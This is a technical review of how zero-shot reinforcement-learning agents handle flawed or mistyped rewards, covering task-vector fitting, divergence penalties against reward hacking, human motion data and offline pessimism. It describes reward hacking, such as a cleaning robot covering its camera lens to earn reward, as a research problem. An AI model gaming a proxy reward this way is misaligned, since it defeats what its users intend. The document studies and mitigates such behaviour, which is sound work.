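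### Fitting the order of rewards instead of their size

Least squares can fit a large reward in a few states poorly, just as it can a rare penalty. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* attributes much of the poor performance of current agents to this. If most states have low rewards, least squares mainly fits those, and it may give a higher effective reward to a mediocre state than to the best one.

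The paper proves that the loss in return is at most the largest error in the reward multiplied by a measure of how differently the agent's policy and the best policy distribute their time over states. If that measure is zero, errors in the reward cause no loss in return. For example, walking right is still the best policy in the corridor without penalties, even though the effective reward is 0.25 at the goal instead of 1, and 0.19 in the cell next to it instead of 0.

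The proposed method, BLS, therefore tries to preserve the order of rewards. It starts from the least-squares task vector z and uses a threshold to divide the sampled states into a high-reward group and a low-reward group. It then adjusts z in small steps to raise the lowest effective rewards in the high group and reduce the highest ones in the low group, with a penalty for moving too far from the least-squares fit. On OGBench, a set of simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, BLS raised the average success rate for all five kinds of features tested. The rate rose from 40.8 to 44.8 percent for FB features and from 32.6 to 45.3 percent for TD-JEPA, a newer method that learns features by predicting future ones. However, FB's success rate in one large maze fell from 51.5 to 45.7 percent. Two methods that first collect rewards over 20 episodes of the new task scored lower on average than both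 BLS and plain least squares.

More features make an agent more faithful only if its task vector uses them well. In one of the paper's tests, which held the number of labelled states fixed, agents that used least squares succeeded 74.3 percent of the time in a maze with 50 features, but 9.2 percent of the time with 500. With BLS, success stayed between about 80 and 88 percent for every number of features from 25 to 1,000. Least squares probably did worse with 500 features because a regression with many features and a limited sample can fit chance patterns in the sample.

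For a user worried about wrong rewards, the grouping matters more than the average gain. In the corridor with correct penalties, the goal is alone in the high group. The middle cells, worth −5, are in the low group with empty cells worth 0, and the adjustment treats them all alike, so the size of a penalty can affect the result only through the least-squares starting point. If the user types +5 by mistake, the middle cells move into the high group, and the adjustment is meant to keep their effective reward high. Exploits are usually among the states with the highest supplied rewards, so a method of this kind could restore lost exploits more reliably than lost safeguards. This is an inference from the algorithm, since the benchmarks measure success at the supplied task and do not test mistaken rewards.

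### Whether exact fidelity is possible

Zheng and colleagues proved that an exact FB representation needs at least one dimension for every state-action pair. Written as a matrix, the successor measure of any policy is the inverse of I − γP, where P holds the probabilities of moving from each pair to each other pair. An inverse matrix has full rank, so its rank, the number of independent rows, equals the number of pairs. The product of F and B has rank at most d, so it cannot match the successor measure exactly if d is smaller than the number of pairs.

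The corridor has ten cells and three actions, so there are 30 cell-action pairs. If rewards depend only on the cell, ten features are enough. With fewer, the error for some rewards can grow without limit. In the agent with one feature, raising the penalties from 5 to 5,000 leaves the task vector at 0.0545 and the predicted return unchanged, while the true return drops below −6,000. Zheng and colleagues prove that such rewards exist but do not show how often users write them. A user whose rewards always change smoothly along the corridor may never write one.

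Zheng and colleagues also tested trained agents with changes to the reward that should not affect behaviour. Multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same number to it in every state, never changes which policy is best, so an exact agent should behave identically after either change. In the small environment of one hallway and two rooms, their FB agent failed this test slightly, and its policy also differed slightly from the best one. In larger environments, adding a constant to the reward formula could in principle change the agent's behaviour.

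The simplified variant, one-step FB, passed the same test almost perfectly. It scored 645 to FB's 246 on a simulated four-legged robot and 378 to FB's 271 on a running robot, but did slightly worse than FB on a two-legged walker. Over ten domains, its score averaged about 1.4 times FB's, although the paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 24 percent.

However, one-step FB estimates a different quantity more exactly, the successor measure of the policy that collected the data, and it improves on that policy only once. Such an agent may assign a low value to an exploit that yields high reward only after a long, coordinated sequence of actions, because it evaluates each first action as though the old policy would choose all the later ones. The stability of the representation, the accuracy with which it encodes the user's reward and the thoroughness of the search for the best policy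 are separate properties, and improving any of them can change how an agent responds to a mistake in the reward.

### Better features without more of them

The quality of features matters as well as their number. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* compared four kinds of features, all with 512 dimensions, on 16 simulated tasks. Features from an untrained network gave an average return of 170, compared with 576 for FB, 580 for PSM (another method that learns successor measures) and 586 for RLDP, the paper's own method. The differences between the three trained methods varied from task to task and were often within the noise.

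RLDP is much simpler than the other two trained methods. It learns features by predicting the features of the next few states from the current state and the actions taken, without reference to any policy. On its own, this training gradually makes the features of different states more alike, which is a problem because an agent can give two states different effective rewards only to the extent that their features differ. If two feature vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.5, the distance between them equals that length. At a similarity of 0.95, the distance is less than a third of that length, and the largest difference in effective reward that a task vector of a given size can create shrinks in proportion. A robot whose features for wet and dry floor have become too similar would need an extreme task vector to reward the two differently, and that vector would distort its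 rewards elsewhere.

RLDP counteracts the drift with an extra training term that keeps the features roughly uncorrelated and equal in size. Even a small weight on this term improved returns. RLDP also avoids some errors about actions missing from the data, because it does not evaluate policies while it learns features. It beat the other methods on five of six tasks with narrow datasets.

### What better fidelity gives each side

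Those who think these agents are more exposed to a wrong reward can argue that some current agents may seem to tolerate flawed rewards only because they fail to represent the flaw. In the corridor, adding one feature made an agent that had ignored a mistyped bonus pursue it forever. As features and task vectors improve, agents that passed earlier tests could start exploiting flaws in the same reward.

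Someone who thinks errors are easier to avoid in these agents can reasonably reply that blurring is not reliable protection. No one chooses which parts of a reward it removes, and it may remove narrow safeguards first. Better fidelity also makes trial and error more useful, because a user who sees the robot misbehave can more safely blame the reward she wrote.

Before the agent acts, a user can check how closely its effective reward matches the one she supplied. The effective reward φ(s)·z is easy to compute on stored states, so a program can list the states where it differs most from the formula she typed. In the corridor with one feature, the list would begin with the middle cells, where she typed −5 and the effective reward is within 0.03 of zero. An agent that treats its reward as evidence could use the same comparison and stop to ask before entering a state with a large gap. The check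 must include the worst states as well as the average, and it covers only the stored states. It would also miss an error in the supplied reward, such as a mistyped +5, if the agent represented that reward perfectly.

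## How far staying near familiar behaviour protects

Even an agent that represents a mistaken reward perfectly may do little harm if it stays near familiar behaviour, since rewards tend to go wrong in situations nobody anticipated. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan prove that if an agent improves enough on the supplied reward without moving too far from a known policy, it also improves on the intended reward. How much this protects the user of a zero-shot agent depends on how well each new reward matches the intended one on familiar behaviour, and the user rarely knows this.

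### Doing worse than a base policy

The guarantee compares the agent with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Laidlaw and colleagues count an agent as a reward hacker if it meets two conditions. The reward it is given must have a positive correlation r with the intended reward on the base policy's states and actions, and by optimising the given reward, the agent must get a lower intended return than the base policy did. The first condition excludes rewards that never made sense, such as the intended reward with its sign reversed.

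The cleaning robot's camera mistakes a covered lens for a clean room. Under the robot's base policy, the room is clean 49 percent of the time and dirty 49 percent, and a cloth covers the lens for the other 2 percent. The supplied reward is 1 whenever the camera sees no dirt, while the intended reward is 1 only in the clean-room state. The two rewards have a correlation of 0.96 over the base policy's states. But if the robot keeps its lens covered, it earns 1 per step on the supplied reward, while its intended reward falls from the base policy's average of 0.49 per step to 0.

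### From correlation to a guarantee

To derive the bound, first standardise both rewards: subtract each one's average under the base policy and divide by its standard deviation there. Call the results P for the supplied reward and T for the intended one. Under the base policy, both now have mean 0 and variance 1, and P splits into a part that T explains and a remainder:

P = rT + e.

The remainder e has mean 0, is uncorrelated with T and has variance 1 − r². Now let a new policy spend a share μ of its time in each state-action pair, where the base policy spends a share b. Averaged over the new policy's time, P gives its gain g on the supplied reward and T its gain on the intended one, both in standard deviations. The two gains can come apart only if e has a high average under the new policy. Since e averages zero under the base policy, its new average is

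Σ (μ − b) e = Σ [(μ − b)/√b] · [√b e] ≤ √χ² · √(1 − r²),

where χ² = Σ (μ − b)²/b is the chi-squared divergence. The inequality is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which says that a sum of products is at most the product of the two root sums of squares. Rearranging gives

intended gain ≥ (g − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r,

which is Theorem 5.1 of *Correlated Proxies*. It holds only if the new policy never does anything that the base policy never does, since otherwise the divergence is infinite.

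The χ² divergence is easy to calculate for a policy that visits only some of the base policy's states, in the same relative proportions as before. If the base policy spent a share p of its time in those states, χ² is 1/p − 1, which gives 1 for a half and 4 for a fifth. With a correlation of 0.8 and a gain of one standard deviation on the supplied reward, the intended gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 when the divergence is 1. When the divergence is 4, the lower bound falls to (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the user may end up worse off.

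For the cleaning robot, the divergence separates two policies that the supplied reward cannot tell apart:

| Policy | Gain on supplied reward | χ² | Guaranteed intended gain | Actual intended gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps the room clean | 0.98 | 1.04 | 0.73 | 1.02 |
| Always covers the lens | 0.98 | 49 | −1.00 | −0.98 |

An agent that maximises its supplied return minus a penalty proportional to √χ² would therefore clean. In the theorem, the right penalty weight is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the supplied reward, so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty.

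Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, improved the bound by solving for the worst intended reward that has the given correlation. Their version is

intended gain ≥ r g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

The new bound subtracts g² because part of the divergence comes from spending more time where the supplied reward is high, which the correlation already accounts for. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, one guarantee rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the other from −0.25 to −0.24. Both bounds are positive exactly when g exceeds √((1 − r²) χ²), so the new bound guarantees larger gains but does not guarantee a gain for any policy that the old one didn't.

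### Rare states and the choice of divergence

Developers of language models usually penalise a different measure, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the logarithm of μ/b over the new policy's behaviour. For the robot that always covers its lens, the KL divergence is 3.9 and χ² is 49. If the cloth had covered the lens for only one moment in 10,000 in the familiar behaviour, the KL divergence would be 9.2 and χ² would be 9,999.

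The difference between KL divergence and χ² divergence matters when an error in the reward is rare but very large. Suppose a simulator glitch adds 1,000 to the supplied reward in a state that the base policy visits once in 100 million steps. The glitch adds only 0.01 to the variance of the supplied reward, so it barely affects the correlation between the supplied and intended rewards. An agent that spends 1 percent of its time in that state, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, gains 10 per step on the supplied reward and nothing on the intended one. Its KL divergence from the base policy is only 0.13, but its χ² divergence is about 10,000.

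In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the error in a language model's reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that errors become rarer only slowly as they get larger, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model. If the error is light-tailed, weakening the KL penalty leads to arbitrarily high usefulness. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, but a formula typed by a user might not. For instance, a formula that divides by a distance can become enormous as the distance approaches zero.

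### Comparing states as well as actions

The usual penalty for language models also compares only actions, measuring how far the agent's choice departs from the base policy's in each state the agent reaches. But small differences in action can add up. In a simulation of insulin dosing, Laidlaw and colleagues show that a policy that tends to give slightly less insulin than the base policy typically leaves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

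A simplified construction from one of their proofs shows how this happens. An agent starts in a good state and can move permanently to a bad one. With γ = 0.99, a base policy that has a 1 percent chance of leaving at each step spends about 50 percent of its discounted time in the good state, while a policy with a 2 percent chance spends 34 percent. The KL divergence between their actions in the good state is only 0.004. If γ is 0.999 and the chances of leaving are a tenth as large, the second policy loses about as much time in the good state, but the divergence between actions is ten times smaller. The chi-squared divergence between the states visited is about 0.11 in both cases.

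A penalty on actions can become too weak if the task is long enough. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, and for a broad class of action penalties, there is an environment in which some policy improves the penalised score but lowers the intended return. A chatbot that answers a single prompt is an exception because its answer does not affect which prompt it receives, so comparing answers is equivalent to comparing states and actions together.

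### What the penalties achieved

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on a language model and three of the simulations that Pan and colleagues had used. In the simulations, the base policies imitated a standard model of human driving, a mixture of real and hand-written pandemic strategies, and an insulin controller tuned by the simulator's designers. For the language model, a small reward model served as the proxy and a much larger one as the intended reward.

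They estimated the ratio μ/b by training a second network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the base policy's. They then subtracted a penalty, based on this network's output, from the reward. The table gives the median intended return over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model |
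|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Actions, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| States, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – |
| States, χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – |
| States and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – |
| States and actions, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |
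| Intended reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty was disastrous in every environment, and every penalty prevented the disaster when set to its best strength. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, the penalties on actions brought almost no further improvement. The best penalty for each environment achieved about 85 percent of the possible improvement over the base policy in traffic and glucose, but only 21 percent in the pandemic, where staying close to past strategies also ruled out most of the good outcomes.

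A fifth test resembles the cleaning robot case. A robot waters tomatoes in a small grid, and when it stands in a sprinkler, all the tomatoes look watered to it. The base policy scored 5.86 on the intended reward, and the policy trained without a penalty scored 2.35. Policies trained with a penalty scored 6.33 with the best penalty on actions and 9.17 with the chi-squared penalty on states and actions.

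The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker than the evidence for comparing states. KL did better in the pandemic simulation, and the two were close for the language model, though chi-squared gave more consistent results. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' answers with the base model's, it preferred the trained model's answers in 52 to 54 percent of comparisons for all five chi-squared runs, but in only 12 percent for one KL run.

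These results also depended on choosing the right penalty strength. With the chi-squared penalty on states and actions at a quarter of its best strength, the traffic score fell to −54.35. At five times the best strength, the glucose score was −113.3, worse than the base policy's. Liu and colleagues point out that the original method picks the strength using the intended reward, which nobody has in practice. For their own method, they chose the correlation value that gave the best worst-case return, but they acknowledge that there is no principled way to select it. They also found that agents trained with the original method still visited some state-action pairs that the base policy never visited, because the network that estimates the ratio had trained too little. Training it longer reduced these visits considerably.

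### The same penalty from another direction

Ollivier arrived at a closely related penalty while working on a different problem. His zero-shot agents do not hedge against doing very badly on some tasks, so in an appendix he penalises the variance of their return across the prior distribution of rewards. Agents trained this way give up some average return to reduce that risk.

He analyses the penalty for a prior called white noise, under which each state's reward is independent of every other state's. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1/ρ(s), where ρ(s) is the state's share of the training data. If a policy spends a share μ(s) of its time in each state, its average reward is Σ μ(s) r(s). Variances of independent terms add, so the variance of this average is

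Σ μ(s)²/ρ(s) = Σ ρ(s) [μ(s)/ρ(s)]²,

the squared norm of the occupancy density μ/ρ. Expanding the square in the chi-squared divergence from the data gives

χ² = Σ (μ − ρ)²/ρ = Σ μ²/ρ − 2 Σ μ + Σ ρ = Σ μ²/ρ − 1,

because both sets of shares add up to 1. The variance is therefore 1 + χ². If the cleaning robot's base policy had collected its training data, the variance would be 2.04 for always keeping the room clean and 50 for always covering the lens.

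Neither paper draws this connection, which is an inference from comparing their formulas. It suggests that staying near the data limits the damage both when the agent is unsure which reward the user supplied, as in Ollivier's analysis, and when the supplied reward may not be the intended one, as in *Correlated Proxies*. Ollivier's penalty uses χ², while the one in *Correlated Proxies* uses its square root, so Ollivier's penalises large departures more heavily.

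Ollivier's agent knows part of the reward, because the task vector fixes the part that its features can express. The derivation therefore keeps only the part of the density that the features cannot express, although his Proposition 9 is worded the other way round. Ollivier suggests that it may be safer to skip this step and penalise the whole density, since the task vector is itself estimated from a finite sample. Skipping it seems essential if the supplied reward may be wrong. Otherwise, an agent with enough features to express every reward would have no penalty to restrain it from pursuing a mistyped bonus.

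For FB agents, Ollivier proposes penalising how much F̄·B(s) varies across the data, where F̄ is the average forward vector over starting points. Multiplied by 1 − γ, this product is the agent's own estimate of μ/ρ. Since B's components are roughly uncorrelated and of equal size, the divergence is approximately

χ² ≈ (1 − γ)² ‖F̄‖² − 1,

where ‖F̄‖ is the length of F̄. A program could compute this before the agent moves and warn the user that a reward will take the agent far from its data. The estimate would probably be too low for policies that dwell in a narrow, rare state, because representations with few dimensions blur such states.

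Using the penalty to choose a policy is harder than measuring it. Laidlaw and colleagues' method keeps training the policy as the penalty changes. An FB agent might avoid this training by adjusting its task vector instead. It would subtract from the vector a multiple of the average of B over the states its policy visits, switch to the policy for the new vector, and repeat. That average is the task vector of μ/ρ, so subtracting it has the same effect as their penalty. But the process might keep alternating between two policies, and the best compromise may be a mixture of policies that no single task vector produces. Neither paper tests such a procedure.

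### What the guarantee takes for granted

A developer who trains an agent on one reward has to judge only once how well it correlates with the intended reward, but the user of a zero-shot agent has to judge this for every reward she supplies. She cannot calculate the correlation without knowing the intended reward, though she may have evidence about it if her reward was learned from labelled states. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if such a reward has a mean squared error of at most a tenth of the intended reward's variance, the correlation is at least 0.9. A formula written for a new task comes with no such evidence, and even for a learned reward, the result assumes that the error is small across the base policy's behaviour and that the labels express what the user wants.

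The user could rate a random sample of recorded states and compare her ratings with the supplied reward. This would expose a reward that is wrong in ordinary situations, but it could easily miss a rare disaster. Suppose the supplied reward has a standard deviation of 1 and matches the intended reward except in one state in 10,000, where the supplied reward is average but the intended reward is 500 lower. The true correlation between the two rewards is about 0.2. A sample of 100 states has a 99 percent chance of missing the bad state, and the correlation in the sample would then be 1.

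Liu and colleagues tested a version of their method that assumes the intended reward is a weighted sum of known features, much as successor-feature agents do. It gave the best worst-case results when the assumption held, but did worse when the intended reward depended on features missing from the supplied reward.

The guarantee may not cover unusual requests, even if the correlation is high. Suppose a user rewards a humanoid robot for keeping its pelvis low, and the recorded pelvis heights follow a bell curve. A robot that always crouches lower than in 99.9 percent of the recordings gains about 3.4 standard deviations, with a divergence of about 999. At a correlation of 0.99, the guarantee requires a gain of more than 0.141 × √999 = 4.5 standard deviations. The robot may still be doing what the user wants, but the theorem does not guarantee it. If the request requires states that are missing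 from the data, such as being on stairs, the theorem does not apply.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which some policy beats the base policy on both rewards but the bound is never positive. In such an environment, an agent that required a positive guarantee would have to keep the base policy.

Finally, the base policy may be poor. Suppose that under its base policy the charging robot spends 30 percent of its time at the charging point, 10 percent in the wet patch and 60 percent elsewhere. The owner sets a penalty of 1 for the wet patch, but a penalty of 3 would match her wishes. Under the base policy, the supplied and intended rewards have a correlation of 0.91. With γ = 0.9 and the weight from the theorem, the route through the water has a penalised score of 0.27 and the dry route 0.22, so the robot takes the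 wet route. Its intended reward then averages 0.37 per step, which is better than the base policy's 0 but worse than the dry route's 0.43.

The guarantee holds here, and by the definition in *Correlated Proxies* the robot has not hacked its reward, because the base policy was in the water even more often. If the base policy is close to optimal, a positive bound ensures that the new policy is at least as close. For a zero-shot agent, the natural base policy is the behaviour in its training data. If that data comes from a robot moving at random, the agent is guaranteed only to do no worse than random movement.

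## What the training data does to behaviour under a flawed reward

Staying close to the training data protects a user only if the data show behaviour she would accept. Reward-free data can come from very different sources.

Some training data comes from exploration algorithms. The ExORL benchmark, which many zero-shot experiments use, contains data collected by several of them. RND heads for states it has rarely visited, and DIAYN learns a set of behaviours that are easy to tell apart. Nobody selected these behaviours for being useful or safe, so how often a state appears in such a dataset doesn't indicate whether people want a robot to be there.

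Other data come from machines doing a job, such as a building's heating controller. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023) note in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* that such logs are common, whereas having an agent explore a real system can be slow, costly or dangerous. The logs are usually smaller and less varied than the datasets zero-shot methods are designed for, because the controllers weren't built to produce variety. People can also demonstrate behaviour, for instance in a motion-capture studio.

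Unlike data from random exploration, logs and demonstrations reflect what people normally do or allow. A robot exploring at random crosses a wet patch as readily as any other part of the floor. If an owner picks up her robot whenever it nears the water, its log will contain hardly any crossings of wet floor, although nobody wrote a rule about water.

### Human movement as a guide

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) introduces FB-CPR (forward-backward representations with conditional-policy regularization), a method that adds demonstrations to the training of an FB agent. The method was used to train Meta Motivo, a model that controls a simulated human body. The demonstrations were 8,902 motion-capture recordings, about 29 hours long in total, of people running, dancing, greeting and throwing. They contain body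 positions but no actions or rewards. The agent learned the effects of its own actions from 30 million steps of practice in a simulator, and used the recordings as a guide to how people move.

FB-CPR first gives each recorded movement a task vector, the average of B over the states in the recording. It then trains a discriminator, D(s,z), a network that estimates the probability that state s, paired with task vector z, came from a recording and not from the agent. If p_M is the frequency of the pair in the recordings and p_π its frequency in the agent's behaviour, the best possible discriminator is

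D = p_M / (p_M + p_π), so that log(D/(1 − D)) = log(p_M/p_π).

A posture that is four times as common in the recordings as in the agent's behaviour has D = 0.8 and a log ratio of 1.39. One that the agent adopts 100 times as often as people do has a log ratio of −4.6. FB-CPR treats this log ratio as a reward for human-like movement and trains a second value function, Q(s,a,z), to predict its discounted sum. The policy for z then learns to choose actions that maximise

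F(s,a,z)·z + α Q(s,a,z), with α = 0.01.

The first term is the usual FB estimate of the task's return. The second amounts to a KL penalty on the states the agent visits. The two terms have different scales, so the small weight does not mean the penalty is weak.

This penalty differs in two ways from one that a user could apply to a doubtful reward. It acts during training, so she cannot strengthen it afterwards. The discriminator also had recorded examples only for task vectors computed from recordings, which made up 60 percent of the vectors used to train the agent. Another 20 percent came from single goal states, and the remaining 20 percent were drawn at random. For vectors unlike that of any recording, the discriminator had to extrapolate what human movement would look like. A mistaken reward could well produce such a vector, although Tirinzoni and colleagues do not test this.

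The agent's basic abilities also depended on the recordings. When Tirinzoni and colleagues trained a plain FB agent in the same simulator without the recordings, it roughly learned to stand up but could not stay standing. Its average return was 24, against 152 for FB-CPR. The experiment therefore cannot show how an FB agent as capable as FB-CPR would have behaved without human data.

### What the human evaluators saw

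The main comparison was with TD3, a conventional algorithm trained from scratch on each task. TD3 scored higher on every automatic measure used for rewards and target poses, but people found its movement much less natural.

| Measure | TD3 | FB-CPR |
|---|---|---|
| Average return on reward tasks | 249.7 | 151.7 |
| Success at reaching target poses | 98% | 48% |
| Judged more human-like, reward tasks | 4% | 83% |
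| Judged more human-like, target poses | 6% | 69% |

Fifty people compared videos of the two agents on 45 reward tasks and 50 target poses, without knowing which agent was which. They judged whether each agent had done the described task and which one moved more like a person. On the reward tasks, they rated the two about equally successful, although FB-CPR had earned only 61 percent of TD3's return. Much of TD3's extra return therefore did not affect whether people thought TD3 had done the task.

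The paper is inconsistent about which agent did better on the target poses. Its main text reports a higher success rate for TD3, but according to an appendix, evaluators judged FB-CPR better. The automatic measurements are clearer: FB-CPR almost never reached poses such as lying down, sitting or doing a push-up, while TD3 nearly always did. Enlarging FB-CPR from 25 million to 288 million parameters raised its success rate on poses to 66 percent and its average return on reward tasks to 180.

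### Vague rewards

Tirinzoni and colleagues also wrote some deliberately vague rewards, which are closer to flawed rewards. Their reward for running gives 1 whenever the square of the body's horizontal speed is above 2, and 0 otherwise. It doesn't specify a direction or a posture, and the threshold is about 1.4 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. TD3 found completely unnatural ways to earn rewards of this kind. FB-CPR moved straight forwards, probably because most of the people in the recordings ran that way.

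Another pair of rewards was for standing still with the right ankle above a height of 0.5 or 1.2. Raising the ankle above 1.2 would satisfy both, but FB-CPR raised it less for the 0.5 threshold, as a person probably would. Training on the recordings seems to have led FB-CPR to behave sensibly where these rewards didn't specify what to do.

The researchers also combined walking with nine arm positions. The original arm-raising rewards favour standing still, which conflicts with walking, so the researchers used a weighted average of the rewards. FB-CPR earned 74 percent of TD3's return, but about 98 percent of the evaluators found its movement more natural. An agent can move naturally and still fail to do what the user asked. In one of these tasks, ASE, an older method that also learns from recordings, moved naturally but held its arms high instead of at medium height.

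The recordings stand in for at least one part of the supplied reward. Some of the benchmark's rewards penalise large control inputs, to discourage rapid, jerky movement. FB-CPR's backward function takes only states, so it cannot represent a penalty on actions. Tirinzoni and colleagues say they rely entirely on training with the recordings to prevent such movement. This works because people rarely move that way, but it would not work for a prohibition that the recordings do not reflect.

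Their method for computing the task vector may even weaken prohibitions. It multiplies each sampled state's contribution, r(s)B(s), by exp(10r(s)), which they found worked better than ordinary regression. A state with a reward of 1 counts about 22,000 times as much as in a plain average. The contribution of a state with a reward of −1 is multiplied by about 0.00005, so a penalty written as a negative reward almost disappears. If the best intended state earns 1 and a user mistakenly gives another state 2, the mistaken state counts about 44,000 times as much. The weighting suits a benchmark in which high reward marks success, but it also magnifies mistakenly high rewards, which create exploits.

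None of these tests used a reward designed to have a harmful optimum, and human-like movement is a poor substitute for such a test. People naturally kick, throw and fall over, so a reward for a high right foot could produce a human-like kick at someone standing nearby. Meta Motivo's observations cover only its own body, so it could not represent that person. FB-CPR also optimised the rewards less thoroughly than TD3 did, which may account for some of its more moderate behaviour. Comparing it with a version of TD3 stopped at 61 percent of its final return would have helped to separate this effect from that of the training data. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* does test flawed rewards without training for the task, but on language models.

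### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

In an earlier study, *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested much more drastic errors in the reward. They trained about 16,000 conventional offline agents, which learn one task from a fixed dataset with rewards attached. They used either the true reward or one of three wrong ones: zero everywhere, random values between 0 and 1, or the true reward with its sign reversed.

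In one task, a simulated one-legged robot must hop forwards quickly without falling. On several datasets, agents with wrong rewards learned to hop well. They often did better than the policy that had collected the data, and in a few cases better than agents with the true reward.

Many offline algorithms are pessimistic: they assign a low value to anything the data do not cover. Suppose a hopping robot's true reward lies between 0 and 1 per step, and the algorithm assumes −1 for every step after the robot leaves the data. If the reward's sign is reversed and γ = 0.9, steady hopping at a true reward of 0.6 is worth −0.6/(1 − 0.9) = −6. Five steps at −0.2 each, followed by a fall that takes the robot outside the data, are worth −0.82 for the five steps and −5.90 for the rest, or −6.72 in total. The robot therefore keeps hopping, even though the reversed reward penalises it, because the algorithm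 assigns a lower value to leaving the data. The study calls this tendency a survival instinct.

The calculation depends on how the data represent a fall. If they mark it as the end of the episode, with no reward afterwards, the penalty for falling is only 0.82, and falling is the better option under the reversed reward. Li, Misra and colleagues removed these endings from the hopping and two-legged walking datasets when they trained with wrong rewards. The effect in a zero-shot agent could also depend on such details of how the data record episodes.

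The instinct keeps the robot upright, but it doesn't by itself make the robot hop fast. If the data also included slow hopping at a true reward of 0.1, slow hopping would have a value of −1 under the reversed reward, far above fast hopping at −6. Good performance therefore requires data in which nearly every behaviour that stays within the data also does the task well.

The theorem in the paper makes this condition explicit. It requires that the data cover everything the best policy does, that the algorithm be pessimistic enough, and that the data have what the paper calls positive bias. Data have positive bias if, for each wrong reward in some class, every policy that does nearly as well as possible on that reward while staying within the data also comes close to the best achievable return on the true reward. When these requirements are met, the learned policy performs nearly as well as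 the best one and rarely leaves the data, with errors that shrink as the dataset and the degree of pessimism grow.

The theorem depends heavily on positive bias, which nobody can verify without knowing the true reward. The study's estimate of this bias is J*/(J* − J), where J* is the best return and J is the lowest true return among agents trained with the three wrong rewards. If J* were 100 and J were 80, the estimate would be 5. The estimate becomes infinite when the worst of these agents matches the best return.

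In the experiments, recordings in the hopping data and some of the two-legged walking data ended when the robot fell, so longer recordings usually had higher returns. The two most clearly pessimistic algorithms generally learned well from such data, whichever reward they were given. Data from expert policies also worked, because staying within the data required acting like an expert. The effect was weaker with more varied data. In one dataset for a running robot, behaviour scored from 0 to nearly 100, and performance fell as the reward departed further from the true one.

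The study also covered 15 robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer. Successful recordings ended with a signal that the agent could stay at the goal forever, while failures ended after 500 steps. With wrong rewards, the two pessimistic algorithms generally matched or beat an agent that copied the recorded actions. However, copying often outperformed even offline agents that had the true reward.

The theorem's conditions for safety are weaker. If the data contain only safe states, and some policy can stay among them, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will rarely leave them under any reward. Li, Misra and colleagues tested this by deleting every unsafe transition from a safety benchmark and training ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. These agents performed about as well as the best specialised safe methods and caused little harm except in one group of tasks. Someone must still identify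 the unsafe states in advance, but they don't have to foresee every future reward. The researchers also warn that data can be biased against what a user wants, in which case even the right reward would not produce the right behaviour.

### Actions that the data do not contain

The agents in the 2023 study were pessimistic, but a plain FB agent is not. It takes the action with the highest predicted value, even if the data don't contain that action in that state. The data can correct a wrong estimate only for the actions they contain.

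Choosing the highest estimate makes this worse. Suppose ten missing actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimated values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates is on average 1.5 too high. The agent picks that action, and training uses its inflated value to estimate the value of the previous step. If this happens at every step with γ = 0.9, the excess can grow to about 15.

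In a simulated maze, Jeen and colleagues found that FB predicted higher values as its datasets became smaller and poorer, while the returns it earned were low. They then removed every leftward movement from a dataset. The remaining data contained enough information to reach two goals, but after a million training steps FB could reach neither because it overestimated the value of the missing actions.

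A robot can fail in this way even when its reward is correct and its task vector represents that reward exactly. The fault is then in its predictions, so rewriting the reward would not reliably help. Someone investigating bad behaviour also has to rule out prediction errors before blaming the reward formula or its compression into the task vector.

Jeen and colleagues proposed two remedies. Value-conservative FB (VC-FB) adds a term to the training loss that lowers the predicted value, F(s,a,z)·z, of actions the agent currently favours and raises it for recorded actions, for every task vector used in training. In the maze without leftward movements, VC-FB reached both goals. Measure-conservative FB (MC-FB) instead lowers the predicted time spent in future states, F(s,a,z)·B(s′), on the assumption that an unfamiliar action probably doesn't lead to any particular state.

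MC-FB assumes that rewards are never negative. When a user expresses a prohibition purely as a penalty, the method can therefore encourage the unfamiliar actions it is meant to discourage. Suppose the reward is −1 in a wet patch and 0 elsewhere. A familiar action leads to 0.73 units of discounted time in the patch, so its value is −0.73. An unfamiliar action leads to far more, but conservative training has pushed the predicted time down to 0.1, so the agent values the action at −0.1 and prefers it. If the representation were exact, adding 1 to the reward everywhere would remove the problem. The familiar action would then be worth 10 − 0.73 = 9.27, and the unfamiliar one, with a total predicted time of perhaps 1, would be worth only 0.9.

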